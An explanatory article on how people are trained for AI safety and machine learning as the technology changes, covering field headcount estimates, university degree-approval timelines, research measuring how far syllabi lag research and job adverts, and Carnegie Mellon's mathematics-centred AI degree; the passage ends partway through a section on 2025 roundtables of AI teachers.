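# Training people for AI safety and machine learning while the models change

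## What a training pipeline is and why it can fall behind

A training pipeline is the series of stages through which people enter a profession, from first exposure to a job. Medicine has an old one, with examinations and licences at fixed points. The pipeline into AI safety is young, as hardly anyone worked on the subject full time before 2017. It has no licence, and newcomers piece their training together from university degrees, online courses, student groups and short research placements. The technology they are learning about also changes while they study it.

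AI safety is research and engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including harm their developers did not intend. One researcher might test whether a chatbot will help a user make a weapon, while another studies a trained model's internals to learn how it arrives at an answer. AI governance covers the laws, policies, standards and institutions that direct how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Machine-learning engineering, a far larger field, is the work of building AI systems that learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, defines its workforce as the people who design, train, fine-tune (train an existing model further for a narrower purpose), scale and deploy AI systems, excluding those who only use AI tools in another job. By that strict definition, the United States had about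 519,000 such workers in March 2026, under 1% of its workforce.

### How many people work on AI safety

Nobody keeps a register of people working in AI safety, so every estimate of their number depends on who is counted. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses "AI safety" to mean all work on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, including policy. It estimates that the field grew from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025.

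Much of that rests on one person's spreadsheets. In *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed every relevant organisation he could find and used team pages, LinkedIn and published work to make what he calls an intuitive guess at each one's full-time staff. His earlier post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), collected the rival guesses of that year, and 80,000 Hours published another in *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working* (2023). The newest figure comes from BlueDot Impact, which runs online AI safety courses and wrote on its website in November 2026 that "only a few thousand people" were working to make AI go well.

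| Date | Estimate | Who counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about 30 | researchers in AI safety groups | Benjamin Todd, in McAleese (2022) |
| 2022 | about 100 | the same | Benjamin Todd, in McAleese (2022) |
| 2022 | about 400 | 300 technical, 100 non-technical, in full-time equivalents | McAleese (2025) |
| 2023 | about 400 (range 200 to 1,000) | people working directly against an AI-related existential catastrophe; some 800 more in complementary roles | 80,000 Hours (2023) |
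| 2025 | about 1,100 | 600 technical, 500 non-technical, in full-time equivalents | McAleese (2025) |
| 2026 | "a few thousand" | no stated definition | BlueDot Impact |

The 2025 count errs in both directions. An academic who replied to McAleese's post pointed out that it covers only the staff of AI safety organisations, so it misses university researchers who do the same work without the label. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which the post lists as having 25 people, thought that perhaps a quarter of them worked on the risks in question.

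The undercounting is probably the bigger problem. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 former BlueDot students now hold full-time AI safety roles. If the total was 1,100 a few months earlier, BlueDot's alumni would make up almost the entire field, which is hard to believe. More likely, the two figures use different definitions of a safety job, and the true total is probably closer to BlueDot's few thousand, though that number comes from a recruiting page and has no published method. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, guessed that the safety staff at the AI companies alone might fit on a single transatlantic flight. By any of these counts, CSET's half a million American developers outnumber the world's safety workers by more than a hundred to one.

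### From first exposure to mentor

First exposure is whatever makes a person take the subject seriously, such as a podcast, a lecture or a friend in a student reading group. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety, asked several hundred people in the field how they got there. According to 80,000 Hours, over 60% named a specific outreach or training project among the main influences on their choice of path. That is a large share, but Coefficient Giving funds projects of this kind, and its survey covered only people who stayed, so we can't tell from it how many others heard the same arguments and did something else.

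Technical grounding comes next. A researcher needs enough mathematics, programming and machine learning to read a paper and rerun its experiment. Someone going into governance is more likely to study economics, law or political science, but also needs a working understanding of how the models behave.

In the supervised research stage, a newcomer works on a real question while someone experienced checks the direction. This stage lasts years in a doctorate and usually a few months in a research fellowship, which is a funded period under a mentor. The hardest skill to learn at this stage is research taste, the ability to choose promising questions, scope a project and set priorities without constant guidance.

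Next comes a first job in an AI company, a university, a non-profit or a government body. Some years later, a few of these people become mentors. The pipeline depends on them because each intake needs supervisors from earlier ones, and experienced supervisors are already scarce. Many people skip stages or take them out of order. For example, an engineer with ten years in industry may need little beyond the reading.

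### Three delays

Three delays can make training fall behind the field. The revision delay is the time between a change in the field and a change in what teachers teach. The completion delay is the time a student needs to finish the training, and the job-search delay is the time between finishing and starting work.

These delays add up. Suppose a lecturer takes a year to add a new result to a second-year course, and a student who hears it graduates two years later and then spends six months finding a job. The result will be three and a half years old when the student starts work. That delay doesn't matter for a theorem in linear algebra, but a statement about what the best AI models can and cannot do will by then describe models that are several generations old.

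Shortening one delay often leaves the others unchanged. A university can rewrite a course every summer, but its students will still need four years to graduate. A six-week course nearly eliminates the completion delay, but its graduates may then search for work for a year.

National statistics show the completion delay. In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, a yearly survey of computing departments, the number of bachelor's degrees awarded rose 11.9%, to a record 45,932, while total enrolment fell 3.1%. The unusually large classes admitted four to five years earlier were only now graduating.

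### How a university approves a new degree

The revision delay is longest when a university wants to create a whole degree. The University of Kansas' *Getting Started*, a guide for its own departments, sets out the usual steps with a duration for each:

1. **Two to three months.** The dean and the department chair look at demand from students and employers and at the strength of the proposed curriculum. They then decide with a strategy team whether to go ahead.
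2. **Four to five months.** Staff write the full curriculum, including any new courses. A university-wide committee checks it against federal rules and looks for possible collaboration between departments, and the college's own governing bodies take their turn.
3. **Three to four months.** Administrators check university policy, admission requirements and the catalogue entry.
4. **Three to four months.** The Kansas Board of Regents, which oversees the state's public universities, considers the proposal, generally after councils of provosts and presidents and a committee of its own have seen it.
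5. **Three to four weeks.** The university notifies its accreditor, the outside body that vouches for its standards, which may ask for more information.

That comes to between 13 and 17 months on paper. The university gives 18 months as the average from idea to implementation.

Other places have similar processes. The University of Nottingham's *Programme design, development and approval* requires a business case for most new programmes, with advice from outside experts, and then opens the curriculum documents to comment from the whole university for two weeks. Anything still in dispute goes to a panel that meets about six times a year, so a department that misses one meeting can lose a couple of months. In Canada, the University of Waterloo's *New Program Approval Process* allows a year and a half for a graduate programme and two and a half years for an undergraduate one. The Texas Higher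 Education Coordinating Board's *Approval Process Flowcharts* (2023) put the state's part of the process at one to three months for a bachelor's or master's degree and six to nine months for a doctorate.

A surprising amount of the time is spent waiting for fixed dates in the calendar. The University of Washington's *New Program Proposal Minimum Timelines* (2026) gives a total of about a year for the two review stages. But several of the reviews happen only during the academic year, so departments should generally expect no students until two academic years after they first give notice. Recruitment adds to the wait. Nottingham publishes its undergraduate prospectus on 1 March of the year before entry, about 18 months before teaching starts. The University of Minnesota's *Academic Plan Approval FAQ* forbids departments to advertise or recruit for a programme until the governing board has formally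 approved it. UNC Charlotte's *Charlotte introduces AI and construction engineering degrees to meet workforce demands*, for example, reports that the board approved two AI degrees on 18 September and that the first students could start the following autumn.

Some approvals come only after teaching starts. Oregon Tech planned to admit the first students to its AI degree in autumn 2026, after its trustees, the state's provosts, a state commission and the regional accreditor had reviewed the programme. The degree becomes eligible for accreditation by ABET, the specialist body for engineering and computing, only after the first class graduates, in about 2030 for a four-year course.

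Competition and other pressure can speed up the creation of new degrees. The Argonaut's *Bachelor of Science in artificial intelligence at UI approved by Faculty Senate* (2026) reports that the University of Idaho's senate approved an AI degree on 3 February 2026, to start in the coming academic year. A former department chair named rivalry with other Idaho colleges as one of the reasons. The senate votes late in the process, so the few months between approval and launch don't include any earlier drafting. Nationally, the number of AI majors rose from five in 2021 to 78 by April 2026, according to *AI Degrees on the Rise*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

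Universities can introduce single courses much faster. Many American universities let a department try out a "special topics" course without the full procedure. Under the University of Memphis' *Curricular Procedures*, a lecturer can propose one on an emerging subject with the department chair's approval, for one semester at a time. RIT's *Special Topics Courses* lets such a course run three times before the university must adopt it permanently or drop it. No programme at RIT lists a temporary course as a requirement, so students who don't choose one can graduate without learning the new material.

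Revising a course also takes time beyond the paperwork, because somebody has to learn the new material well enough to teach it. Michael Clarkson, a computer scientist at Cornell, says in *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (MarketWatch, 2026) that courses take a huge investment, down to training the teaching assistants. Syllabi lag measurably behind research even where no committee holds up changes.

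### A degree begun in September 2022

A student who started a four-year computer science degree in September 2022 entered a field where programmers could already buy an AI assistant that finished a line of code or a short function. Anyone with an OpenAI account could also have a language model write a passable paragraph. ChatGPT came out that November, before the end of the student's first term.

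By graduation in 2026, companies were using AI agents for jobs that would take a programmer hours. These agents are models that take an instruction in plain English, write the program, run it, read the error messages and try again. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes entry-level software development as "work increasingly done by AI agents".

If a department had thought of an AI degree on the day ChatGPT appeared and moved at Kansas's average pace, the degree would have been ready around the end of May 2024. Its first students would have started that autumn, when the student in question was entering the third year of the old degree, and graduated in 2028. A special-topics course was the realistic way to keep up, and a quick department could have offered one by autumn 2023.

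The job market had weakened before the first lecture. Hollingsworth and Forster (2026) report in *As the coding boom fades, computer science grads focus on AI skills* that software development postings on the job site Indeed peaked in early 2022. They put unemployment among recent graduates in computer science and computer engineering at around 7.1%, and attribute part of it to the large number of students who enrolled during the boom.

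That rate understates the trouble, because it counts anyone with any job as employed. It would include Damia Sargent, whom MarketWatch interviewed. She began a computer science degree in Utah in 2023, finished it in 2026 and now works as a cashier at a fast-food restaurant. She owes $96,000 in student debt and is looking for work as a web developer. Hollingsworth and Forster write that Jack Zemke, who left Tulane University a year earlier, sent out hundreds of applications to little effect. Then his group project on an AI search tool interested a man he met at a conference, whose civil engineering firm wanted an AI evangelist. A year later Zemke moved from there to an AI start-up. The conversation at the conference helped him more than the applications had, and it was about the most current thing he had worked on.

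### Computer science in 2026

Enrolment in four-year computer science degrees in the United States rose from 148,886 in 2018 to 232,539 in 2024, then fell 11% the next year to 206,442, according to MarketWatch's figures from the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center. The Center's later reports, which cover computer and information science together, show the decline continuing. *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports a drop of 8.4% at four-year institutions from the previous spring. *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports drops of 12.4% at four-year institutions, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% among graduate students. Total enrolment across all subjects barely changed that autumn, so students are avoiding this subject in particular. The Computing Research Association found that the number of new entrants fell at every level in 2025, with the largest drop,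 15.0%, among doctoral students.

Employers are still hiring programmers. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) reports that American software job listings rose 15%, led by senior and AI-related roles, while employment among young developers fell 20%. This is awkward for course designers, because employers want the experience that people used to get in junior jobs.

Demand for AI teaching has gone up because students of other subjects want it. Virginia Commonwealth University has set up an AI minor for them, and ABC News describes a psychology student there who hopes it will help her get into graduate school. Purdue has made AI a graduation requirement. Computer science departments hired staff to teach their own majors but now teach more students from other subjects, and some have more teachers than they need. Brian Rosenberg, a former president of Macalester College,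 told MarketWatch that a university that gave tenure to ten computer scientists five years ago can do little to move those resources elsewhere. But Northwestern needs more teachers, even though its computer science staff doubled during the boom and the number of incoming majors has started to shrink. The department is so busy teaching non-majors that its chair is trying to hire three more professors.

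## How far university courses lag behind research and hiring

Approval timetables show only how long a department must wait for permission to teach something. It was hard to find out how old the material is by the time students hear it, because the usual student records leave out what the courses contained. In *The Education-Innovation Gap*, the Yale economists Biasi and Ma (2022) used a computer to compare the text of 1.7 million American syllabi with 20 million journal articles. They gave each syllabus a score, the education-innovation gap, which is higher the more closely the syllabus resembles old research relative to recent research. Other researchers have compared syllabi with job adverts, which is closer to what most students care about but harder to do well.

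### Putting a number on a syllabus

The method starts with a dictionary of the keywords that appear on journal articles. For every syllabus and article, a program counts how often each dictionary term occurs and divides by the document's total. This turns each document into a list of shares, or a vector.

Common words would swamp this list. "Programming" turns up all over computer science syllabi and tells you little about any one of them. So the program multiplies each share by a weight:

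weight of a term = ln (number of earlier documents ÷ number of earlier documents containing the term)

A term that appears in nearly every document gets a weight near zero. The program counts only earlier documents, to be fair to courses that were ahead of their time. *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success* (Biasi and Ma, 2025) gives the example of Andrew Ng's machine-learning course at Stanford in the early 2000s. The phrase "machine learning" later became so common that its weight would be too low to reflect how new the course was if the program counted all documents, including later ones.

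The next step is to compare each syllabus with each article by cosine similarity. The program multiplies the two vectors term by term, adds up the products and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the documents use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. Then comes the score itself:

gap = average similarity to articles 13 to 15 years old ÷ average similarity to articles 1 to 3 years old

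This example uses invented numbers, with a dictionary of three terms and 1,000 earlier documents. "Algorithm" appears in 500 of them, "support vector machine" (a method popular in the 2000s) in 50, and "transformer" (the design behind today's language models) in another 50. The weights are ln 2, or 0.69, for the common term and ln 20, or 3.00, for the two rare ones. For simplicity, the same weights apply to every document.

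| Term | Syllabus from 2020 | Article from 2006 | Article from 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| algorithm | 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.41 | 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35 | 0.5 × 0.69 = 0.35 |
| support vector machine | 0.3 × 3.00 = 0.90 | 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50 | 0 |
| transformer | 0.1 × 3.00 = 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 × 3.00 = 1.50 |

The syllabus vector has length 1.03, and each article's vector has length 1.54. The similarity to the old article is (0.41 × 0.35 + 0.90 × 1.50) ÷ (1.03 × 1.54), or 0.94. The similarity to the recent one is (0.41 × 0.35 + 0.30 × 1.50) ÷ (1.03 × 1.54), or 0.37. The gap is 0.94 ÷ 0.37, about 2.5. Without the weights it would be only 1.3, because "algorithm" would dominate both comparisons. If the lecturer replaced one of the three mentions of support vector machines with a second mention of transformers, the gap would fall to 1.

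Real scores lie much closer to 1, because each one averages over all the articles in a three-year window. In a 2023 revision, Biasi and Ma stopped using the same windows for every subject and instead based them on the age of the articles that researchers in each field cite. The recent window is typically centred about two years back and the old one about 16, though the old one ranges from 12 years in medicine to 36 in religion. They later inverted the ratio, multiplied it by 100 and renamed it frontier knowledge proximity. A higher score now means a newer course.

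The average in the national sample is 107, so the typical syllabus is slightly closer to recent articles than to old ones, though not necessarily up to date. The score can rank courses by how new their vocabulary is, but it can't show how many years behind a course is.

Biasi and Ma checked their measure of how new a course's content is in several ways. Graduate courses score as newer than introductory ones, as they should, and for science and engineering courses the results barely change when patents replace articles as the standard of what is new. Syllabi with more recent readings also score as newer, but the correlation has a magnitude of only 0.06. Biasi and Ma attribute this to textbooks, whose publication dates are a poor guide to what a lecturer covers. That is plausible, but the age of the readings is the most obvious independent sign of a course's age, and it gives the measure little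 support.

### Lecturers matter more than universities

The 1.7 million syllabi come from about 540,000 courses at some 800 four-year institutions between 1998 and 2018, roughly 5% of all courses taught. The non-profit Open Syllabus collected them from public websites, and the sample overrepresents very selective universities.

Courses differ a great deal, but hardly any of the difference depends on the university. In the 2025 paper, Biasi and Ma divided the variation in scores among five possible sources. In the national sample, instructors account for 39% of it, courses for 30%, the year for 4%, the field for under 1% and the university for 0.3%. In a separate Texas sample, courses account for 26% and instructors for 21%, and the university's share is again 0.3%. A student who wants current material would do better to ask who teaches the course than to go by the university's name.

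A course's score tends to stay flat while the same person teaches it, then rise when someone new takes over. The average rise is only about 0.1 points, while the middle half of courses spans about eight points. In science and engineering, the rise is too small to distinguish from chance. This is consistent with the 39%, because instructors can differ widely from one another even if the average replacement is only a little more current than the person who left.

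Active researchers teach newer material, especially in graduate courses and on topics close to their own work. These effects are also around a tenth of a point. So a department that assigns its machine-learning course to a machine-learning researcher can expect some improvement, but not necessarily a large one.

Selective universities teach more current material. Biasi and Ma estimated that lecturers would need to replace 8% of the average syllabus at a non-selective college to make it as current as one at the "Ivy-Plus" universities (the Ivy League, Stanford, MIT, Duke and Chicago). In the 2023 revision, private, larger and higher-spending universities still look more current when each characteristic is analysed separately, but these relationships stop being statistically significant when all the characteristics are analysed together. The number of papers the staff publish and the background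 of the students remain significant. Universities with poorer students, or with more Black and Hispanic students, teach older material even after allowing for admission test scores. Biasi and Ma still count this unequal access among their three main findings in the current version of the study, now titled *Frontier Knowledge in Higher Education*.

The papers' conversions of scores into percentages of content are somewhat suspect. According to the 2022 version, a lecturer would have to replace about half the syllabus to move a course from the 25th to the 75th percentile. The 2023 revision gives about 70%, which the change of windows might explain. But the 2025 paper gives 79% in its introduction and about 30% for the Texas courses in a later section, even though the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles is about eight points in both samples. The conversions are too inconsistent for a dean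 to quote, but the ranking of courses doesn't depend on them.

### What newer courses did for students in Texas

Universities with more current courses also produce more PhDs, more patents and higher earners, but they admit different students, so this correlation alone is weak evidence that the courses are responsible. Biasi and Ma (2026), in *Frontier Knowledge in College and Student Success*, tried to separate the effect of the courses from differences between the students. They matched 459,415 syllabi from seven public universities in Texas, including UT Austin and Texas A&M, with 107 million publications and the records of the students who took the courses.

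The study relies on the fact that students choosing next term's courses can see the last syllabus but not the new one. Students who pick more modern-looking courses may also be more ambitious than their classmates, but they can't choose based on changes the lecturer hasn't published yet. So when two students pick courses whose old syllabi looked equally current, it is close to random which of them gets the more updated course.

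Biasi and Ma compared students at the same university with the same major and starting year. They controlled for the previous scores of the courses each student took and those she passed over, and for family income, test scores, sex and race. They also removed each instructor's usual score, because a change of lecturer might alert students to an update. They counted everyone enrolled on the first day of term, so that students who dropped a course after seeing an update were still included. The characteristics of the students in a course did not predict how its content would change, which supports the assumption that students encountered updates by luck. However, they checked what students could see at registration only for spring 2025, while the syllabi end in 2022.

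The 2025 draft gives the size of the main effects, based on a slightly larger set of 469,100 syllabi and about 508,000 students. Each figure is the effect of raising the average score of a student's courses by one standard deviation.

| Outcome | Average | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Graduating | 77% | +2.8 percentage points |
| Graduating in the major first declared | 56% | +1.6 percentage points |
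| Going on to graduate school in Texas | 15% | +1.6 percentage points |
| Earnings 1 to 3 years after graduation | $14,990 a quarter | +3.4% |
| Earnings 4 to 6 years after graduation | $19,672 a quarter | +7.1% |

In the abstract of the 2026 version, Biasi and Ma add that grades rise and students finish sooner, but they don't say by how much. They suggest that new material keeps students engaged and that long exposure to it builds skills employers pay for.

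Biasi and Ma equate one standard deviation with changing 63% of the median syllabus, though their own simulation implies closer to 20%. Even at the lower figure, that would have to be the average change across all of a student's courses, so a department that modernises one module should expect a small fraction of these gains.

The effect on graduation is larger for undergraduates (4.3 points) than for graduate students (1.1). When Biasi and Ma split the students by admission test score, they found the largest effect, 3.7 points, among those without a score, most of whom transferred from two-year colleges. Among students with scores, those in the middle fifth become 2.9 points more likely to graduate, but those in the bottom fifth become 1.3 points less likely, perhaps because newer material is harder for students who are already struggling.

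Richer students gain most in earnings. Four to six years after graduation, the effect is 13% for students from families with incomes above $80,000 and 7% for those from families with incomes below $20,000, with no detectable effect in between. For graduate school, Biasi and Ma found the largest effect among the poorest students in their 2025 draft, 3.4 points against 1.3 for the richest group. In their 2026 abstract, they instead report larger gains for students with stronger preparation and more family resources. Because this finding reversed between versions, it is too fragile to base a policy on.

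Another weakness of the earnings results is that Texas records cover only people who work in Texas, and 38% of students never appear in them. Students with more current courses are about 15% more likely to be missing, perhaps because they found jobs in other states. The true effect on earnings is larger than the estimate if the best-paid students leave, and smaller if those who leave do badly.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the new content from the effect of the effort put into writing it. A lecturer who rewrites a course over the summer may teach it with more energy that autumn, and adjusting for the lecturer's usual score doesn't account for an unusually good year. The results also depend heavily on that adjustment. Without it, the effect on graduation rises to 7.3 points, and the effect on staying in the same major turns negative.

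Still, this is the best available evidence that the age of a syllabus affects students. Updates that students couldn't foresee were followed by higher graduation rates and pay, which would be odd if the score picked up only fashionable words.

### Comparing syllabi with job adverts

A course can keep up with published research and still leave out skills that employers want. *Understanding the Skills Gap between Higher Education and Industry in the UK* (Jaiswal, Kuzminykh and Modgil, 2024) compares job adverts and courses in AI, which 61 British universities offered at undergraduate level by March 2024, up from 26 in 2017. It uses 158 job adverts collected from LinkedIn between December 2023 and February 2024, and the web pages of AI courses at 30 highly ranked universities. A program picked out the most frequent phrases in each set and sorted them into 12 categories of skill.

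The job adverts and university courses matched closely on the core skills of programming and machine learning, which together made up about 72% of the skills in the adverts and 71% of those in the courses. Data science had twice as large a share of the adverts as of the courses, and for maths and statistics the gap was more than 300%. Universities gave more space than employers to knowledge of particular industries, such as health care. Ethics was a small category in both.

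The figure for maths is hard to believe. Maths and statistics made up about 7% of the skills in the adverts, so a gap of that size would put them at around 2% of an AI degree. But Jaiswal and colleagues say that these courses teach probability, optimisation and algebra. More likely, much of the maths is taught in modules with names like "Machine Learning", where a count of phrases on a web page won't find it. The researchers also quote an American study that put the demand for maths at around 37%. British employers surely don't want only a fifth as much maths as American ones, so the two teams must have counted differently.

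Phan, Kuzminykh and Ghita (2026), in *Understanding the Skills Gap between Higher Education Institutions and the Software Engineering*, made a similar comparison for software engineers. They used 300 job adverts posted on Indeed between December 2023 and March 2024, and the module lists of 30 British undergraduate degrees, compiled in November 2023. Half of the degrees came from the top of a national ranking and half from the bottom. They sorted the adverts and modules into ten categories from standard classifications of the field, then scaled the adverts' figures to add up to 100%.

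| Category | Share of modules | Share of advert demand |
|---|---|---|
| Programming languages | 18.0% | 17.4% |
| Software design and planning | 16.5% | 19.8% |
| Databases | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| System structures (cloud, distributed systems) | 8.2% | 14.7% |
| Testing and verification | 8.2% | 9.0% |
| Development frameworks | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Configuration management | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| Application domains (finance, health care) | 3.4% | 10.1% |

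By these figures, universities teach too much about databases and too little about cloud systems and the industries that use software. A university's ranking made little difference in most categories.

The two British studies share an author and a method, and their adverts date from the same winter, but their findings on industry knowledge conflict. Jaiswal and colleagues found that AI courses teach too much of it, while Phan and colleagues found that software courses teach about a third of what employers ask for. AI jobs may differ from software jobs in this respect. But Phan and colleagues searched the adverts for words such as "banking", "fintech" and "healthcare", and a bank will use one of those words to describe itself even if it doesn't expect applicants to know about banking. Their search terms for design and planning included "requirements", a standard heading in job adverts, which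 may help explain why that category turned up in 89% of them.

The disagreement with earlier work in Sweden is similar. Phan and colleagues describe a 2023 tool, the Job Market AnalyseR, which searched job adverts for technical terms drawn from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow. Its makers found growing demand for Docker and Kubernetes, programs for packaging software and running it on many machines, but the curricula they reviewed barely mentioned either. The British study places both programs under configuration management, which universities seem to teach slightly more than employers want. That category also includes Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code, so a degree that taught plenty of Git but no Kubernetes would show a gap only in the Swedish study.

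The British figures are also inconsistent. The percentages of adverts that mention each category all fit a total of 106 or 212 adverts, but none fits 300. Software engineering makes up 37.7% of modules overall, but 43.8% at the top universities and 39.9% at the bottom ones, which can't all be true of the same 30 degrees. The large gaps, such as the one for cloud systems, might remain after a correction, but differences of a few percentage points mean very little.

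Comparing adverts with syllabi can mislead even when the arithmetic is right, because employers list tools and lecturers list concepts. A student who has taken a good course on distributed systems can learn Kubernetes fairly quickly, but a program that matches words will count it as missing from the syllabus. Employers also leave out skills they take for granted, which Phan and colleagues suggest is a reason databases appear so seldom in the adverts they studied. Neither British study followed any graduates, so it is unknown whether students from the better-matching degrees found work more easily.

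### Measuring AI courses

All of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. The national syllabi end in 2018 and the Texas ones in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. The British job adverts date from early 2024 at the latest, before companies handed much programming to AI agents. A study published in 2026 can therefore describe a job market that its readers will never enter, so research on course revision has the same delay as the courses.

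A score based on leading journals will also miss much of the field's work, because machine-learning researchers publish most of their work at conferences or post it online, and AI companies describe new models in their own documents. The score's time windows are too wide as well. By the original definition, a course taught in 2026 counts as current if it resembles articles from 2023 to 2025, so a lecturer could describe the abilities of models from three years ago and still get a good score.

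We also can't learn much about computer science in particular from the Texas results, because Biasi and Ma group it with the rest of science, technology, engineering and mathematics. For that whole group, the effect was 3.8 points on graduation and about 9% on long-run earnings, with no detectable effect on graduate school. The group includes biology and civil engineering, so its results may not hold for computer science, where the newest material goes out of date so quickly. The 7% average rise in pay appeared four to six years after graduation, which suggests that what those students learned kept its value for a while, though a lecture on the quirks of one AI model may not.

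The scoring method gives widely taught terms a low weight, so a course neither loses nor gains credit for teaching classics. The scores therefore can't show whether a department should build on lasting foundations, as Carnegie Mellon does in its AI degree, or rewrite courses every year around current models, as some lecturers at Stanford and Harvard do. Relying only on rewriting is risky. The students in the bottom fifth in Texas were less likely to graduate when their courses moved closer to the research frontier, and AI courses now attract many students from other subjects who arrive with little mathematics or programming.

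## Carnegie Mellon's AI degree and the case for a stable mathematical core

Carnegie Mellon University opened the first undergraduate AI degree in the United States in autumn 2018, four years before ChatGPT. The university has since replaced some of the courses, but the degree still covers the same subjects. Reid Simmons, the roboticist who first directed the degree, thinks students who know enough mathematics and statistics can pick up each new generation of tools without retraining.

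### What AI majors study

AI majors at Carnegie Mellon take the same basic computer science and mathematics as the university's other computer science students. They also study statistics and probability, computational modelling, machine learning and symbolic computation, in which a program works with explicit facts and rules instead of patterns learned from data. *Carnegie Mellon Launches Undergraduate Degree in Artificial Intelligence* (Spice, 2018) also promised a strong emphasis on ethics. According to a copy of the degree's home page on Morning Dough, students will take courses in ethics and social responsibility.

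*Carnegie Mellon University*, a self-study guide from AI Hardware Engineer Roadmap, lists strict prerequisites for one core course, AI & Machine Learning I, most of them in mathematics. Students must have finished linear algebra, a course in mathematical foundations and a programming course. They must also have taken, or be taking, probability and a second calculus course.

The degree program is small. Students first have to get into the School of Computer Science, and they choose AI as their major in the spring of their first year. The university planned for no more than 100 AI majors at a time, in a school of about 735 undergraduates. *CMU's AI Undergraduate Program Will Confer Its First Degrees* (Spice, 2020) reports that the first cohort had 18 students, most of whom had never taken an AI course, and that the total had reached 96 by May 2020. *Artificial Intelligence Degree Prioritizes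 Math Skills* (Blake, 2026) gives a total of 120. Students in any other subject can now take AI as a minor or a second major.

### What has changed since 2018

Carnegie Mellon University's admissions page, *Artificial Intelligence*, lists the same subjects as it did in 2018: computer science, maths, statistics, computational modelling, machine learning and symbolic computation. The courses that teach them have changed. In spring 2026 the university replaced two older courses with AI & Machine Learning I, which is followed by AI & Machine Learning II.

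A lecturer could have taught most of the new course in 2018. The first 12 of its 25 lectures cover search, games, decision trees, regression and basic neural networks. Two lectures in late March cover transformers and the attention mechanism inside them. One lecture covers AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend, and another at the end of term covers ethics.

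For homework, students build their own versions of three famous systems: AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012; AlphaZero, a game-playing program from 2017; and GPT-2, a language model from 2019. GPT-2 was already seven years old when the course was new, but it is small enough for a student to build, and later language models share its basic design. The 2026 reading list is even more conservative. It still includes Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, which was the optional textbook in *Concepts of Artificial Intelligence* (Simmons, 2020).

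Electives can change faster. A degree's rules usually set how many electives a student must take and from which areas, so a department can add or rewrite a course without getting a new degree approved. Blake reports that the AI degree has kept adding courses this way, including some on generative AI.

A course can also change a great deal while keeping the same name. Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning in Production* (2026) is the twelfth offering of a course first taught in autumn 2019. It now covers everything from older machine-learning methods to language models and AI agents, the last two of which the 2019 version could hardly have included. Students deploy a system, then run and update it for several weeks under heavy use. The course is meant for students with some experience with data.

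### Do foundations outlast tools?

According to Blake, Simmons argues that mathematics and statistics are more fundamental to machine learning than any software library. Graduates who understand them don't have to start again when the dominant library changes, as it already has once since the degree began. Google's TensorFlow was the most popular library when the first students enrolled, and the 2026 course teaches its rival, PyTorch.

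The mathematics of training shows what he means. Take logistic regression, a method from the 1950s that can estimate the probability that an email is spam. To train it, a programmer first measures how wrong each estimate is:

loss = −ln (probability the model gave to the right answer)

If the model gave the right answer a probability of 0.25, the loss is 1.39. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 1 it is zero. The program then changes each of the model's internal numbers, or weights, a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

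new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the loss

Developers train language models to predict the next word using the same loss and variations on the same update. The model has billions of weights instead of a few dozen, and the "right answer" is whichever word came next in the text. Students need probability to understand the first formula and calculus to find the slope in the second, and linear algebra lets them do the sums for all the weights at once. Carnegie Mellon students learn logistic regression seven weeks before transformers. Someone who learned logistic regression in 2018 already knew a good part of how GPT-2 would work.

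Jared Leinbach designed his own AI major at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, when "neural networks" was the fashionable phrase, and graduated in 1988. He told Spice that the degree opened doors throughout his career, although most of his work had nothing to do with AI. Spice considers many of the ideas Leinbach studied remarkably similar to current ones.

Other universities doubt that a traditional core is enough. When Northwestern announced its AI major, it argued that the AI industry wants technical skills that differ from core computer science, according to CBS News' *Northwestern University will offer undergraduate AI major in McCormick School of Engineering*. Its students will learn to deploy systems on GPUs, the chips that run most AI, and to build software that people interact with. A graduate who can derive the update rule but has never kept a model running for customers still has a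 lot to learn in a first job. The experience of Shashank Ojha, one of Carnegie Mellon's first two AI graduates, partly supports this objection. He joined Nuro, which makes delivery robots, and told Spice that he probably wouldn't have had the skills for the job without his robotics courses.

The usual reply is that practice with current systems matters but goes out of date quickly, so it belongs in projects and electives, and the core should stay as it is. An American lecturer consulted in 2025 worried that a student with a degree focused on language models would find a decade later that the field had moved on. Taylor Berg-Kirkpatrick of UC San Diego, which has its own new AI major, wants rigorous training "in both foundations and emerging techniques".

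Simmons has the stronger argument on mathematics, since the formulas above have survived every change of software so far. But that doesn't make every traditional course foundational. Years of practice writing code by hand once seemed foundational too, and teachers now disagree about how much of it students need.

### What American AI teachers disagreed about in 2025

*Developing Strategies to Increase Capacity in AI Education* (Cowit, Tadimalla and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 online roundtables, each 75 minutes long, held for the Computing Research Association. The 202 participants came from 130 colleges and universities and 12 companies and non-profits, in 41 states. Most were university staff who teach AI or run AI programmes.

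The organisers grouped people by type of institution so that staff from rich research universities wouldn't dominate the discussion. Even so, 83 of the 202 people were in groups for established research universities. The only community college group discussed infrastructure, so two-year colleges had little say about mathematics, although many students who lack enough mathematics start there.

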